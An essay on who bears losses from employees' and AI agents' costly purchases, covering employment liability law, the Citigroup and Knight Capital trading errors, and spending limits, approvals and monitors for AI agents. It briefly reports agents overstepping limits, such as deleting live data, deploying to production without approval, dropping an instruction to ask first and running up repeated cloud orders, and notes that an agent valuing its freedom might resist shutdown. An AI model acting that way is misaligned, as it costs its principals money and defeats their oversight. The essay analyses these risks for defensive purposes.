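California gives employees considerable protection. Section 2802 of its Labor Code requires employers to reimburse employees for necessary expenditures and losses that result directly from doing their jobs or obeying instructions. This includes obeying an unlawful instruction, unless the employee believed it was unlawful. Employees cannot waive this right. If the manager had bought the equipment on a personal card, the company would normally have to repay the $18,000. Whether an expenditure or loss was "necessary" can be disputed, and the state's Supreme Court has said this depends partly on whether the employee's choices were reasonable.

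Section 2802 is less clearly a defence when the company paid the supplier itself and then sues the manager. Section 2865 of the same code makes employees liable for losses caused by a "culpable degree of negligence". But for many workers, California's wage orders forbid employers to recover cash shortages, breakages or lost equipment unless they show dishonesty, a wilful act or gross negligence. So the employer usually bears the cost of an ordinary mistake, but the employee can sometimes still be liable.

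German courts use a more explicit scale. An employee who was only slightly negligent pays nothing. For ordinary negligence, the court divides the loss between employer and employee. An employee who was grossly negligent or caused the loss deliberately normally pays in full. In 1994 the Federal Labour Court extended this scheme from especially hazardous work to all work done for the business. When dividing a loss, courts consider the employee's pay and position, the danger of the task and whether the employer could have insured against the loss. They reason that the employer should bear some of the risk because it organises the work and profits from it.

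Even gross negligence does not always make an employee fully liable. In 2010 the Federal Labour Court considered the case of a cleaner at a radiology practice who had tried to silence a scanner's alarm but pressed the wrong button and shut down its magnet. The damage came to more than €30,000, and she earned €320 a month. The courts found her grossly negligent but limited what she owed to a year's pay, €3,840.

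In the best-known English case, however, the employee had to pay for his mistake. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked with him. The employer was liable to the father, and its insurers paid. The insurers then sued the son in the employer's name to recover the money. The House of Lords decided by three votes to two that the son had broken the duty of care in his employment contract and had to repay it.

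The decision was unpopular, and a government committee examined it. British insurers then agreed not to bring such claims over injuries to fellow employees, except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. In *Morris v Ford Motor Co* (1973), the Court of Appeal also refused to let a company that had agreed to cover Ford's liability pursue the careless Ford employee. But the rule survives, and the insurers' agreement does not help an employee who wastes money without injuring anyone. In *Janata Bank v Ahmed* (1981), the Court of Appeal upheld an award of more than £34,000 against a bank manager who had carelessly lent the bank's money. His case is closer to the present question than *Lister* because he was doing the job he had been given.

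The engineer who set no cumulative limit is an employee too, so these rules would apply if the company tried to recover the $76,000. An English employer could in principle sue for all of it if the omission was careless. A German court would first have to decide how careless the omission was, and might well reduce the engineer's share because the company had not set a ceiling either.

### Officials who can be made to repay

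US federal certifying officers face much harsher rules. Before the government makes a payment, an officer certifies that the facts are correct and that the payment is lawful. Under section 3528 of title 31 of the United States Code, the officer must repay the government if the payment was illegal or improper, or was incorrect because the certificate was inaccurate or misleading. The government does not have to prove carelessness, and the amount can far exceed the officer's salary.

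The statute lets the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, relieve an officer of this liability in two cases. The first is when the officer relied on official records and could not have discovered the truth with reasonable diligence. The second is when the government took on the obligation in good faith, no law specifically prohibited the payment and the government received value for it. An officer who is unsure can ask for a ruling before certifying. In practice, a careful officer is well protected, but after a loss must apply for relief rather than wait for the government to prove fault.

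Personal liability makes sense for a certifying officer, whose main job is to refuse improper payments, because it gives the officer a reason to resist a superior who wants the money paid today. It would suit a purchasing manager badly, because a manager who refused every doubtful purchase would buy too little. The liability also concerns whether payments are lawful and correct, so an officer who properly certifies a lawful purchase does not have to repay it merely because it was wasteful.

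### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets Limited in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but instructed the bank's system to sell $444 billion. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the value in dollars. Two UK regulators later fined the firm.

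The system then made the mistake harder to notice. The trader checked the order's value in one field, which should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price of about $7,684. The price feed was down, so the system used minus one as the price and displayed minus 58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

A warning box then listed 711 messages, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, which a trader could override, and the trader overrode them all without reading to the end of the list. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, one message concerned the basket's total value. It was at the bottom of the list and reported only that the total could not be found because market data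 was missing.

Hard blocks, which nobody on the desk could override, stopped $248 billion of the sale. A final box displayed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Later controls stopped or suspended most of that amount, and an algorithm was releasing the rest gradually. Citigroup had still sold $1.4 billion of shares when the trader noticed the error and cancelled the order, about 15 minutes after placing it. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the basket starting to trade, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

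The London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Its main hard limit was $2 billion for each stock. The 349 orders in the mistaken basket averaged about $1.3 billion, so most of them passed. The $76,000 night had the same gap, on a much smaller scale. Citigroup's New York desk had used a limit on the total since 2013, and according to the FCA such a limit would have cancelled the whole basket. The firm added a $4 billion limit in London 11 days after the incident. This is still about 69 times the sale the trader intended, so it would block another $444 billion error but not a $3 billion one.

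Staff were also supposed to monitor these orders, but the team that normally did so was on leave, and the colleagues covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, about £61.6 million in total according to the Bank of England. Both fines were reduced by 30 per cent because the firm settled. The FCA (2024) reported that the firm had not disputed its findings. Both regulators accepted that the trader had made the initial error, but they penalised the firm for weak controls. The PRA considered the failings more serious because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018. In May 2018, another mishandled order had cost the firm $2.7 million.

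The trader had no authority, in the sense used here, to sell $444 billion of shares, because nobody could have thought the bank wanted it. But the trader was not defying anyone, and the bank had made its soft limits easy to dismiss. The notices are addressed to the firm, so they are poor evidence of how Citigroup treated the trader. Fortune says nobody has publicly identified the trader. Citigroup may have judged the trader harshly for approving a $196 billion sale without noticing, but it could not have recovered much of the $48 million from one person's pay.

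### Why firms absorb mistakes and punish breaches

A company can spread losses over thousands of decisions and insure against some of them, while a single loss may ruin an employee. The company also keeps the profit when a decision turns out well. An employee who had to pay for every bad purchase, without a share in the good ones, would avoid useful risks or ask for approval of everything, and the company would lose most of the benefit of delegating. The employee would also have a strong reason to hide mistakes. The Citigroup trader cancelled the order without reporting to anyone first. If worry about personal liability had made the trader hesitate for another few minutes, the delay could have been very expensive.

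A spending limit is partly a decision about how much the company will risk on one person's judgement. If a manager with a $20,000 limit wastes $18,000, the company has lost money it had agreed to risk. It may decide that the manager is bad at the job and lower the limit, or even dismiss them, but it has less reason to ask for the money back. If the manager spends $30,000 without asking, the company never agreed to that risk, even if the purchase turns out to be a bargain.

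Breaches are also easier to judge. Anyone can see that a $30,000 purchase exceeds a $20,000 limit, but deciding whether an employee chose equipment carelessly may take weeks and depend heavily on hindsight. Punishing a breach also discourages later ones. But an employee may exceed a limit by accident, and the law does not always treat breaking an instruction as intending the loss. German courts consider the employee's degree of fault for the damage as well as for the breach, so even an employee who deliberately breaches a limit does not automatically have to pay for all the resulting damage.

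The reasons are better documented than how often firms act on them. Companies seldom publish how they treat employees who waste money through an honest mistake, and public accounts of employees punished for breaking spending rules tend to involve something worse than a mistake. *Employee Terminated for Violation of Company Policy and Amtrak Vendor Suspended* (2019), from the Office of Inspector General at Amtrak, the US passenger railway, reports that a superintendent in Los Angeles lost his job after awarding more than $22,000 of work without a formal agreement. He had also accepted gifts from the owner of the company that got the work, so we can't tell from this case what Amtrak would have done about the missing agreement alone.

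## Which spending controls for employees work on an AI agent?

The Amtrak superintendent lost his job, and most employees with a spending limit know they could lose theirs. An AI agent has no job, salary or savings, so a company cannot control its spending by threatening it. But some controls do not depend on the buyer's motives. For example, a card with a $2,000 limit blocks a $3,000 purchase whether a person or an agent attempts it. Such controls still work on an agent if they count all of its spending in time.

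### The threat of dismissal

The law professor Noam Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, sorts the usual ways of controlling people who act for others into incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Incentives include profit shares and the prospect of penalties. Enforcement means ending the relationship, imposing the penalties or damaging the person's reputation. Kolt argues that all three are harder to apply to AI agents. He is most convincing about incentives, where he quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's observation that "robots don't necessarily care about money".

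Kolt thinks it could backfire to build an agent that valued its own money so that a fine would matter to it. The agent might put its financial interests ahead of its user's, which is the conflict that agency law is meant to prevent. Similarly, an agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

Kolt also argues that incentives address the wrong problem. The main worry with human agents is motivation, as when a chief executive puts their own interests ahead of the shareholders', but with AI agents it is often competence. The DN42 and Codex losses fit this description, since neither agent gained anything by repeating itself. Employees make honest mistakes too, and firms usually absorb the losses, so the contrast is not absolute. But an employee worried about their job may reread an odd order or telephone a manager before placing it, whereas an agent does so only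 if somebody has trained or instructed it to.

Dismissal also removes a bad employee. Kolt warns that switching off an AI agent may be expensive where a lot depends on it, and that some agents may be able to resist, but neither is much of an obstacle with an overnight computing job. However, a company that starts another agent the next day with the same model and instructions has in effect rehired the employee it just dismissed. To get a different result, it has to change the model, the instructions or the limits. It can still dismiss the engineer who set them, so the threat of dismissal keeps some force against a person.

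### Limits per order

A limit on each order also restrains an employee's total spending, though nobody designed it to. Each order takes the employee time and effort, and 40 similar orders in one night would probably strike them or a colleague as strange. An agent can place the fortieth order as easily as the first, so a limit on each order does not restrain its total spending in the same way.

Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends account rules that stop an agent from renting expensive types of machine. He says that an agent restricted to small machines "caps its own damage", but the restriction limits only the cost of each machine, not the total cost. In the DN42 case, it could have blocked the 48-processor machines, which would have helped a great deal, but the agent could still have repeatedly submitted a template for small machines.

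Limits per order are still useful because they stop a single absurd purchase. For changes to live systems, the nearest equivalent is to restrict which operations the agent can carry out. No spending limit would have saved PocketOS's data, because the deletion was a single action with no price.

### Cumulative limits and automatic refills

A cumulative limit works on both agents and employees because software keeps a running total and refuses any order that would exceed the limit. The software should count each order when the agent places it, as ICANN does with its own commitments, rather than when the bill arrives.

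A spending ceiling can stop a job before it is finished. If the engineer in the $76,000 case had set a ceiling of $3,000, the software would have allowed one order of $1,900 and blocked the second. The company would have saved $74,100, but the job might have been left unfinished. A ceiling of $4,000 would have allowed two orders. A sensible ceiling is the estimated cost of the job plus whatever the company is willing to lose to keep it from stopping early.

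A single spending limit should also cover all the agents working on the task. Kolt notes that some agents can create others to help them. If each helper had its own $4,000 limit, ten helpers could spend $40,000 without any of them exceeding it.

A prepaid balance can limit total spending, as it did for Anthropic's office shop, but not if it refills automatically. Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, had a prepaid balance for his AI coding sessions that refilled by $1,000 whenever it ran out. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, reports that Jenkins checked his usage on his phone during dinner and found that a weekend's work had cost him $1,000. Albergotti's $5 top-ups worked the same way. No refill size caps the total, but small refills make each charge easier to miss, and with large ones the last charge may pay for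 a lot of unwanted work.

Many of Maxio's employees have spending limits and must ask for approval to exceed them. The chief executive, Jenkins, has no such limit, but an agent doesn't spend more carefully because its user is senior. Jenkins called the bill "pretty annoying" and not much money, which seems fair for a company on its way to $100 million in annual revenue. But he learned of it only because he happened to look.

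### Alerts that arrive after the money has gone

A budget alert does not limit spending. According to InfoQ, AWS's billing data can lag up to 24 hours behind the spending. AWS's budget tool can also trigger restrictions on an account, but it uses the same delayed data, so the restrictions may take effect only after the money has been spent.

The amount an agent can spend after it crosses the alert threshold is easy to calculate:

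extra spending = spending per hour × (hours until the alert arrives + hours until somebody stops the agent)

Suppose the 40 orders in the $76,000 case took eight hours, or one every 12 minutes. The agent would have spent $9,500 an hour and passed the $3,000 estimate with its second order, 12 minutes after the first. With a 24-hour lag, an alert set at $3,000 would have reached the engineer the following night, about 16 hours after the last order. An alert set at $100 would have arrived 12 minutes earlier.

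Twenty-four hours is the longest delay InfoQ gives, so some alerts will arrive sooner. But a company can get an earlier warning by monitoring purchases instead of charges. AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, records the rental of a machine within minutes. If the third order had set off an alarm within five minutes, and the engineer had needed another half an hour to wake up and stop the agent, the agent would have placed five orders in total, costing $9,500. That is more than three times the estimate, but an eighth of the actual bill.

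This arrangement requires someone to be on call. A small firm that lets an agent work overnight because everyone is asleep needs a spending limit that works without them.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Long before companies used language models, software was losing money faster than people could react. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had an automated system called SMARS that sent its customers' orders to the market. On 1 August 2012, SMARS had 212 small orders from retail customers to process. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described what followed in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

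SMARS sent millions of orders in 45 minutes, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, according to the SEC. By the time Knight stopped the system, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 of the stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in the other 74. It lost over $460 million on these unwanted positions, or about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes.

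Knight had set capital thresholds for the firm. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary for law students, explains that Knight had not linked its risk-monitoring tool to order entry. Crossing a threshold therefore did not stop the next order, and Knight kept sending orders while its technology staff looked for the fault.

Knight also missed a warning before the market opened that morning, when its system sent certain employees 97 automated emails that identified an error. According to a legal note on Mondaq, nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC considered them an opportunity to fix the problem in time, but an alert is a weak control unless someone is responsible for reading it.

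Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the rule requiring brokers with market access to control their risks. The SEC (2013) said this was its first enforcement action under the rule. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale, mentions controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

SMARS differed from the agent in the $76,000 case in three ways. It was not an AI agent, it malfunctioned rather than carrying out a plan, and nobody could argue that Knight's customers had authorised millions of orders. These differences matter much less for choosing a control than for deciding who was at fault, because an enforced limit on the firm's total position would have stopped SMARS whatever the cause of the error.

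### Limits on speed

Employers rarely need to limit how fast an employee can buy things. With an agent, a limit on orders or dollars per hour gives people time to respond, but it does not cap the total. If the agent in the $76,000 case had been limited to two orders an hour, it would still have placed 16 in eight hours and spent $30,400.

The right hourly spending limit depends on how quickly the company would notice a problem. A company willing to lose $6,000 that relies on 24-hour-old billing data can let its agent spend only $250 an hour. Over an eight-hour night that comes to $2,000, which is less than the job was supposed to cost. If somebody could stop the agent within an hour, the same company could allow $6,000 an hour. A company with slow alerts must therefore either limit its agent so tightly that it can do little work or risk a large loss.

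A limit on repetition may be more useful than a limit on speed alone. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's guidance for organisations that use agents, suggests an alert when an agent makes too many repeated calls to a tool within a set time. In one of its case studies, Cyber Sierra's agent fills in security questionnaires and its answers are scored automatically. The software ends the run if an answer fails three times. A similar rule might have stopped the DN42 agent from submitting its template repeatedly, or Codex from rereading the same data for days.

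### Approving every step

If a person must approve every action, nobody has to predict which one will be expensive. The engineer would have seen the third order for a $3,000 job and could have refused it. A check beforehand could also have saved PocketOS's data, which watching the agent failed to do.

The drawback is that the person has to stay and pay attention. If the engineer must sit up all night to approve 40 orders, the company has saved little by using an agent. Kolt cites an article by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who find it somewhat circular to rely on people to monitor systems designed to outperform people. The programmer Simon Willison argues that making people click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour.

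Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the best data on what people do when they can choose. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code, its coding agent, and from the programming interface through which other businesses run agents on Claude. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but could examine only one action at a time in the interface data.

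Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch to full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of their sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the time from when the agent starts work until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions.

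Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and intervening when necessary. This is plausible, but there are other explanations. The approval and interruption figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than most to trust an agent from the start. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

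The results are also weak evidence about agents that work while everyone is asleep, because they come from interactive sessions, in which the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and the user was often present. About 17 per cent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, had got stuck or was doing too much. Albergotti might have caught his loop for the same reason if he had been at the keyboard, but he was travelling.

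On the programming interface, some human involvement was apparent in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Claude produced these estimates, and they are probably too high, because Anthropic's staff checked a sample and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that people approve 93 per cent of agents' permission requests. The figure is secondhand, and it is weaker evidence of careless approval than it looks, because a careful reviewer would also approve most requests if most were sensible.

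### Approving only costly or irreversible steps

Anthropic recommends against rules that would require a person to approve every action, because they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Its study measured how people supervise agents, not how many expensive mistakes they catch, so it cannot show that watching an agent is as safe as approving each action.

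There is still a strong case for requiring approval for fewer steps, because reviewers can then focus on those where mistakes matter most. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions on its programming interface were irreversible. A reviewer who checked only those could consider each one carefully.

That percentage is an imperfect guide to the risk of overspending. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. Renting a machine may look reversible because the company can switch it off, but the company does not get back the money for the hours already used. The estimate is also based on individual actions, and a harmless action can become costly when an agent repeats it.

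A price threshold for approval has the same weakness as a limit per order. If the engineer had asked to approve any order above $2,000, the agent would still have placed all 40 orders without needing approval. A better rule would require approval when the running total passes the estimate. The engineer would then have received one request, at the second order, and could have raised the ceiling or stopped the job. If nobody answers the request, it should count as refused. This rule takes far less attention than approving every order, but it still fails if the engineer approves the request without reading it.

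Deletions and changes to live systems need a different trigger for approval, since the first such action may do all the damage. It makes sense to require approval every time the agent proposes an action the company could not undo.

### Separation of duties

Employers split a purchase between two people partly because both are unlikely to make the same mistake. A second AI agent can check the first faster than any person could. Kolt calls this promising but potentially perilous. The checking agent can fail in the same ways, and people who trust it may rely too heavily on agents.

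Some coding agents now have automatic checkers. Cursor says that its checker blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews and that about 7 per cent of chats that use it are interrupted at least once. Cursor's figures show that the checker seldom interrupts users, but not how many harmful actions it lets through. Willison prefers Anthropic's version to constant approval requests, but notes that it would still have failed to prevent the harmful action in 11 per cent of the cases he discussed.

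A checker that misses 11 per cent of bad orders could still miss all 40, because the checks would not be independent. The orders were nearly identical and each was within the limit, so a checker that found nothing wrong with the first might well find nothing wrong with the rest. If the checks were independent, the chance of missing even three bad orders in a row would be about 0.1 per cent. The checker would need to see the running total to catch the problem.

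Preventing the agent from changing its own spending limits matters more. An agent that works under an engineer's login can do whatever the engineer can, which may include raising the limit. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a person or department accountable for it, and no more access than the person who authorises it has. Amazon employees described nearly the opposite practice before the Kiro disruption, when AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them.

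### Later review

An agent's work is in one respect easier to review than an employee's. Kolt notes that developers can design agents to record their activities automatically and in detail. With such records, the finance director will not have to rely on anybody's memory of the night to find out what the agent bought. But the records can be enormous, and Kolt points out that monitoring identifies problems without preventing them.

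How much money a review can save depends on how soon it happens and whether the company can reverse the charges it finds. If Albergotti had checked his card charges every evening, he could have stopped the loop after losing little more than $100.

Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, takes this into account in its IT department. Its agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. These actions are all reversible, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a solution, but an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes and releases to live systems. The division seems sensible, although the description comes from Dayos and does not say how many mistakes the agent made.

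An employee may also learn from a bad review, but an agent will usually repeat the mistake unless somebody changes its instructions, tools or limits. A review of an agent therefore needs to end with a change to one of them.

### What Singapore asks of organisations

IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework in May 2026, after receiving comments from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June. The framework is guidance that asks organisations to limit an agent's risks before deploying it, make particular people accountable for it, use technical controls throughout its life, and give users the information and training to use it responsibly.

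IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee everything agents do. It suggests requiring human approval at chosen points, including high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as payments, and unusual behaviour such as picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add other conditions, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount. That condition alone would not have flagged the 40 orders, but a rule about unusual behaviour might have if the engineer had defined "unusual" to include a job that had exceeded its estimate.

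The framework also asks companies to check the people who give approval, for example by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take to decide. IMDA says that a low rejection rate may signal rubber-stamping, though it may equally mean that the agent is performing well. A company could tell the difference by occasionally including a test request that any attentive reviewer would refuse.

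Where possible, IMDA wants companies to build limits into the system rather than only write them into the agent's instructions. The agent working on Summer Yue's inbox, for example, lost its instruction to ask first. A $4,000 limit enforced by the payment system would still hold if that happened. IMDA also suggests denying an action by default when the approval process fails, for example because nobody can reach the supervisor. Under that rule, the agent that put a bug fix into production while the head of engineering was off work would have had to wait for his approval.

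### A signed mandate for the payroll

One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can record an authoriser's limits in a form that software can enforce. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues the agent a "Verifiable Credential of Intent". This is in effect a signed digital mandate that lets software check who granted the authority and what it covers.

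The mandate applies to one payroll cycle. It states which employees' records the agent may use, the rates for compulsory contributions and the limits on expense claims. It also caps the combined bank transfer at total base salaries plus a margin. If base salaries were $200,000 and the director allowed a $10,000 margin, the agent could not transfer $260,000, however it had calculated that figure.

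The agent cannot overrule the mandate, because every action it takes must pass through a protected area of the computer's hardware. Software there compares the action with the mandate, blocks anything outside it and records the attempt in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The agent works with reference numbers and never sees salaries or bank details, which the protected area handles.

This brings permission much closer to authority. In the $76,000 case, a mandate with a $4,000 ceiling would have put the finance director's idea of a reasonable total into the system that placed the orders.

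A signed mandate does not guarantee that its spending ceiling is sensible. It also would not stop the payroll agent from paying the wrong employee if the payment met the other conditions and the total stayed below the ceiling. The finance director might have signed a mandate for $100,000 to avoid being woken up. The agent could then have spent the same $76,000, but the company would have had a record of who had agreed to risk it.

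## Is a company bound by an unexpected purchase its agent made?

Under US law and the UN's Model Law, an order at an ordinary price will usually bind the company even if no human saw it. If the company refuses to pay because nobody there wanted the purchase, the outcome depends largely on what the supplier knew or should have known. The supplier may have seen only an order from the company's account, and not the signed mandate that records how much the finance director was willing to let the agent spend.

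### Actual and apparent authority

A company can act only through people, so the law needs rules about when a human agent's promise binds the company. In US law, a human agent has actual authority if they reasonably believe, from what the company has said or done, that it wants them to act as they do. A written spending limit gives express authority, while a job can imply authority that nobody has written down. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, an article on AI agents that make purchases, gives the example of a whiskey bar manager in charge of the menu, who can buy supplies for non-alcoholic cocktails in January without specific permission.

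Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a purchase binds a company if the company's own words or conduct led the supplier to reasonably believe that the buyer could act on its behalf, even if the buyer had no actual authority. Suppose a bar's owner privately tells the manager to spend no more than $500 with any distributor, and she orders $2,000 worth of spirits from one that has supplied her for years. The owner must pay the distributor, though he can still discipline the manager.

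Stern and Greenwood illustrate apparent authority with a manager who tells a distributor that she is authorised to buy. The distributor's belief must be based on something the owner did, such as making her the manager or paying for her earlier orders. Her word alone is not quite enough, because an impostor could say the same.

The rule protects suppliers from limits they could not have known about. It also puts the loss on the business that chose the buyer and could have told its suppliers about the limit. Both reasons apply just as well when the buyer is software.

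### Why an AI agent fits only by analogy

In law, agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. IMDA's working group started from the position that AI agents are neither human nor legal persons. Stern and Greenwood also say that software cannot make agreements for itself or be liable under them.

Actual authority is awkward to apply to an AI agent because the test depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and a court would struggle to decide what a language model believed. The court could instead ask how a reasonable person would have understood the instructions, which would give the same answer in most cases.

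A bigger difference arises when the agent has neither kind of authority. A human agent who wrongly claims to have authority usually has to compensate the supplier. An AI agent has no money to pay compensation, so a supplier that cannot hold the company to the contract might have nobody else to sue.

Apparent authority is easier to apply to AI agents. A company that connects an agent to its cloud account gives the cloud provider good reason to treat orders from that account as the company's. In the $76,000 case, the provider didn't know about the $3,000 estimate and had no reason to ask.

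Stern and Greenwood argue that a business which runs an AI shopping agent for its customers might itself be their legal agent. If so, it would owe them a fiduciary duty, a strict obligation to act in their interests. To decide, a court would consider factors such as the terms the customers accepted and how they set up the software. Stern and Greenwood suggest that some providers may prefer to be independent contractors to avoid this duty. But an independent contractor can also be a legal agent, so the label would not necessarily protect them.

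### The US rule on electronic agents

Most US states had laws allowing software to form contracts long before language models could make purchases. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is a model statute that every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the resulting terms. An electronic agent and a human can also form one. The Act defines an electronic agent to include any program that a person uses to start or respond to a transaction without an individual's review.

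In their official comments, the drafters treat such a program as a tool and hold its user responsible for the results. They assumed that programs would act only within their preset instructions, but foresaw that more autonomous ones might appear and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 similarly bars denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". A company is more likely to dispute that the action is attributable to it than to argue that software cannot make contracts at all.

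Under these rules, a company cannot escape a contract on the ground that nobody there saw the order. It can still argue that the contract was a mistake. Section 10 of the Uniform Act lets a person avoid the effect of an error they made while dealing with an electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to correct it and they acted promptly. That helps a customer who types 100 instead of 10 on a shopping website, but not a company whose own agent orders too much.

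Such a company would have to rely on the general law of mistake. When only one side is mistaken, US courts usually release it from the contract only if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The mistaken side must also not have taken on the risk of the mistake.

### Article 7 and the person who uses the system

UNCITRAL's Model Law starts from a similar point to the US rule but is more detailed about whose order it is. Article 7 attributes an order to whoever used the system to place it, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure for attribution, for instance by joining a trading platform whose rules include one. An unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny attribution.

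According to UNCITRAL's guide, the right person is the one with the strongest link to the action. The relevant factors may include:

- who deployed the system;
- who controlled its settings and the action;
- who benefited from the action;
- the nature and purpose of the contract;
- the customs of the trade and the parties' past practice.

The person does not need to have known about each step the system took.

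In the $76,000 case, all of these factors point to the company. They point to different businesses if another business runs the agent as a service. That business deployed the agent and chose the $2,000 limit, but the finance director's company asked for the job and received the computing time. If the orders went through the company's own cloud account, the company probably has the stronger link to the purchase. If the service business rented the machines in its own name and resold the time, the cloud provider would have reason to seek payment from that business instead. UNCITRAL says that the person who uses a system need not be its operator.

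The engineer started the agent but was using it for the company, so article 7 does not make the engineer personally a party to the 40 contracts. UNCITRAL leaves agency law in place, so a person can use a system on behalf of someone else.

### Two orders for chairs

UNCITRAL's general principle is that a business using an automated system in its trade bears the risk of what the system does. Under the optional article 8, however, the other party cannot rely on an action if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. Article 8 has no rule on which side must prove these conditions. The parties can agree to a different rule, so a supplier's standard terms might remove this protection.

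Suppose a company tells its agent to furnish a meeting room for 12 people, and the agent orders 60 chairs at the ordinary price of $150 each, for a total of $9,000. It is debatable whether the company could reasonably have expected this. The company would argue that nobody expects 60 chairs in a room for 12, and the supplier would reply that agents are known to misjudge quantities. But the supplier did not know about the meeting room, and an order for 60 chairs is normal. The second condition therefore fails, and the company has to pay for the chairs unless the supplier agrees to take them back.

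Now suppose the agent orders one of these chairs for $37,500, 250 times the ordinary price. The company can refuse to pay, because it could hardly have expected that price and any furniture seller would realise that no buyer meant to pay it. This is true even if the seller's website accepted the order automatically, because article 8 also covers what the seller should have known. A seller that deliberately listed the chair at $37,500 to catch a careless agent would have an even weaker case.

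Most bad purchases are closer to the first order than the second. A $450 chair might be overpriced, but some buyers pay three times the usual price for quick delivery, so the seller has little reason to suspect a mistake. Article 8 seldom protects a company from a purchase that was merely foolish, though it can when the price is absurd.

It would probably not help with the $76,000 night either. The agent paid the normal price for every machine, and many cloud customers suddenly rent a lot of computing power. The company would have a better argument if it had never before spent more than $15 a month, since all the circumstances count under article 8.

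The first condition may also become harder to meet as people learn more about agents. UNCITRAL treats the information a company received about the system as relevant, although it accepts that the company may not have understood that information. A company that has read repeated warnings about duplicate orders will struggle to claim that one surprised it. A company whose agent has already run up $76,000 in one night could hardly claim to be surprised if it happened again.

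### *Quoine v B2C2*

A dispute over prices about 250 times the market rate reached Singapore's highest court. On 19 April 2017, an oversight at Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, cut its pricing program off from outside market data. The program stopped placing new orders on the exchange, and few other orders were left.

B2C2, a trading company, used software that normally set its prices based on the other orders on the exchange. When there were too few orders, the software used a preset price of 10 bitcoin for each ether, another cryptocurrency. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

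Some of Quoine's other customers had borrowed money to trade. The exchange's software now calculated, wrongly, that they no longer had enough collateral, and it automatically bought ether on their behalf to close their positions. B2C2's offers were the best available. It received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, which would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued because the exchange's terms made completed orders irreversible.

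Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the customers had bought by mistake and B2C2 had known it. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument four to one in 2020. The majority reasoned that the programs could not know anything, so the court should consider what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. B2C2's programmer had set the price of 10 bitcoin to protect the company when there were few orders on the exchange. He had not foreseen that a buyer would accept that price only by mistake. The majority also held that the customers' mistake did not invalidate the contracts, because it was about how the exchange worked and not about the contracts' terms.

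The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, concluded that a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, so he would have allowed Quoine to reverse them. In his view, the fact that no human had been watching did not entitle B2C2 to keep the profit.

The second condition of article 8 is much closer to Mance's approach than to the majority's, because it covers what the seller should have known. Article 8 still might not have changed the result, since B2C2 could have argued that the exchange's rule against reversals was an agreement to the contrary.

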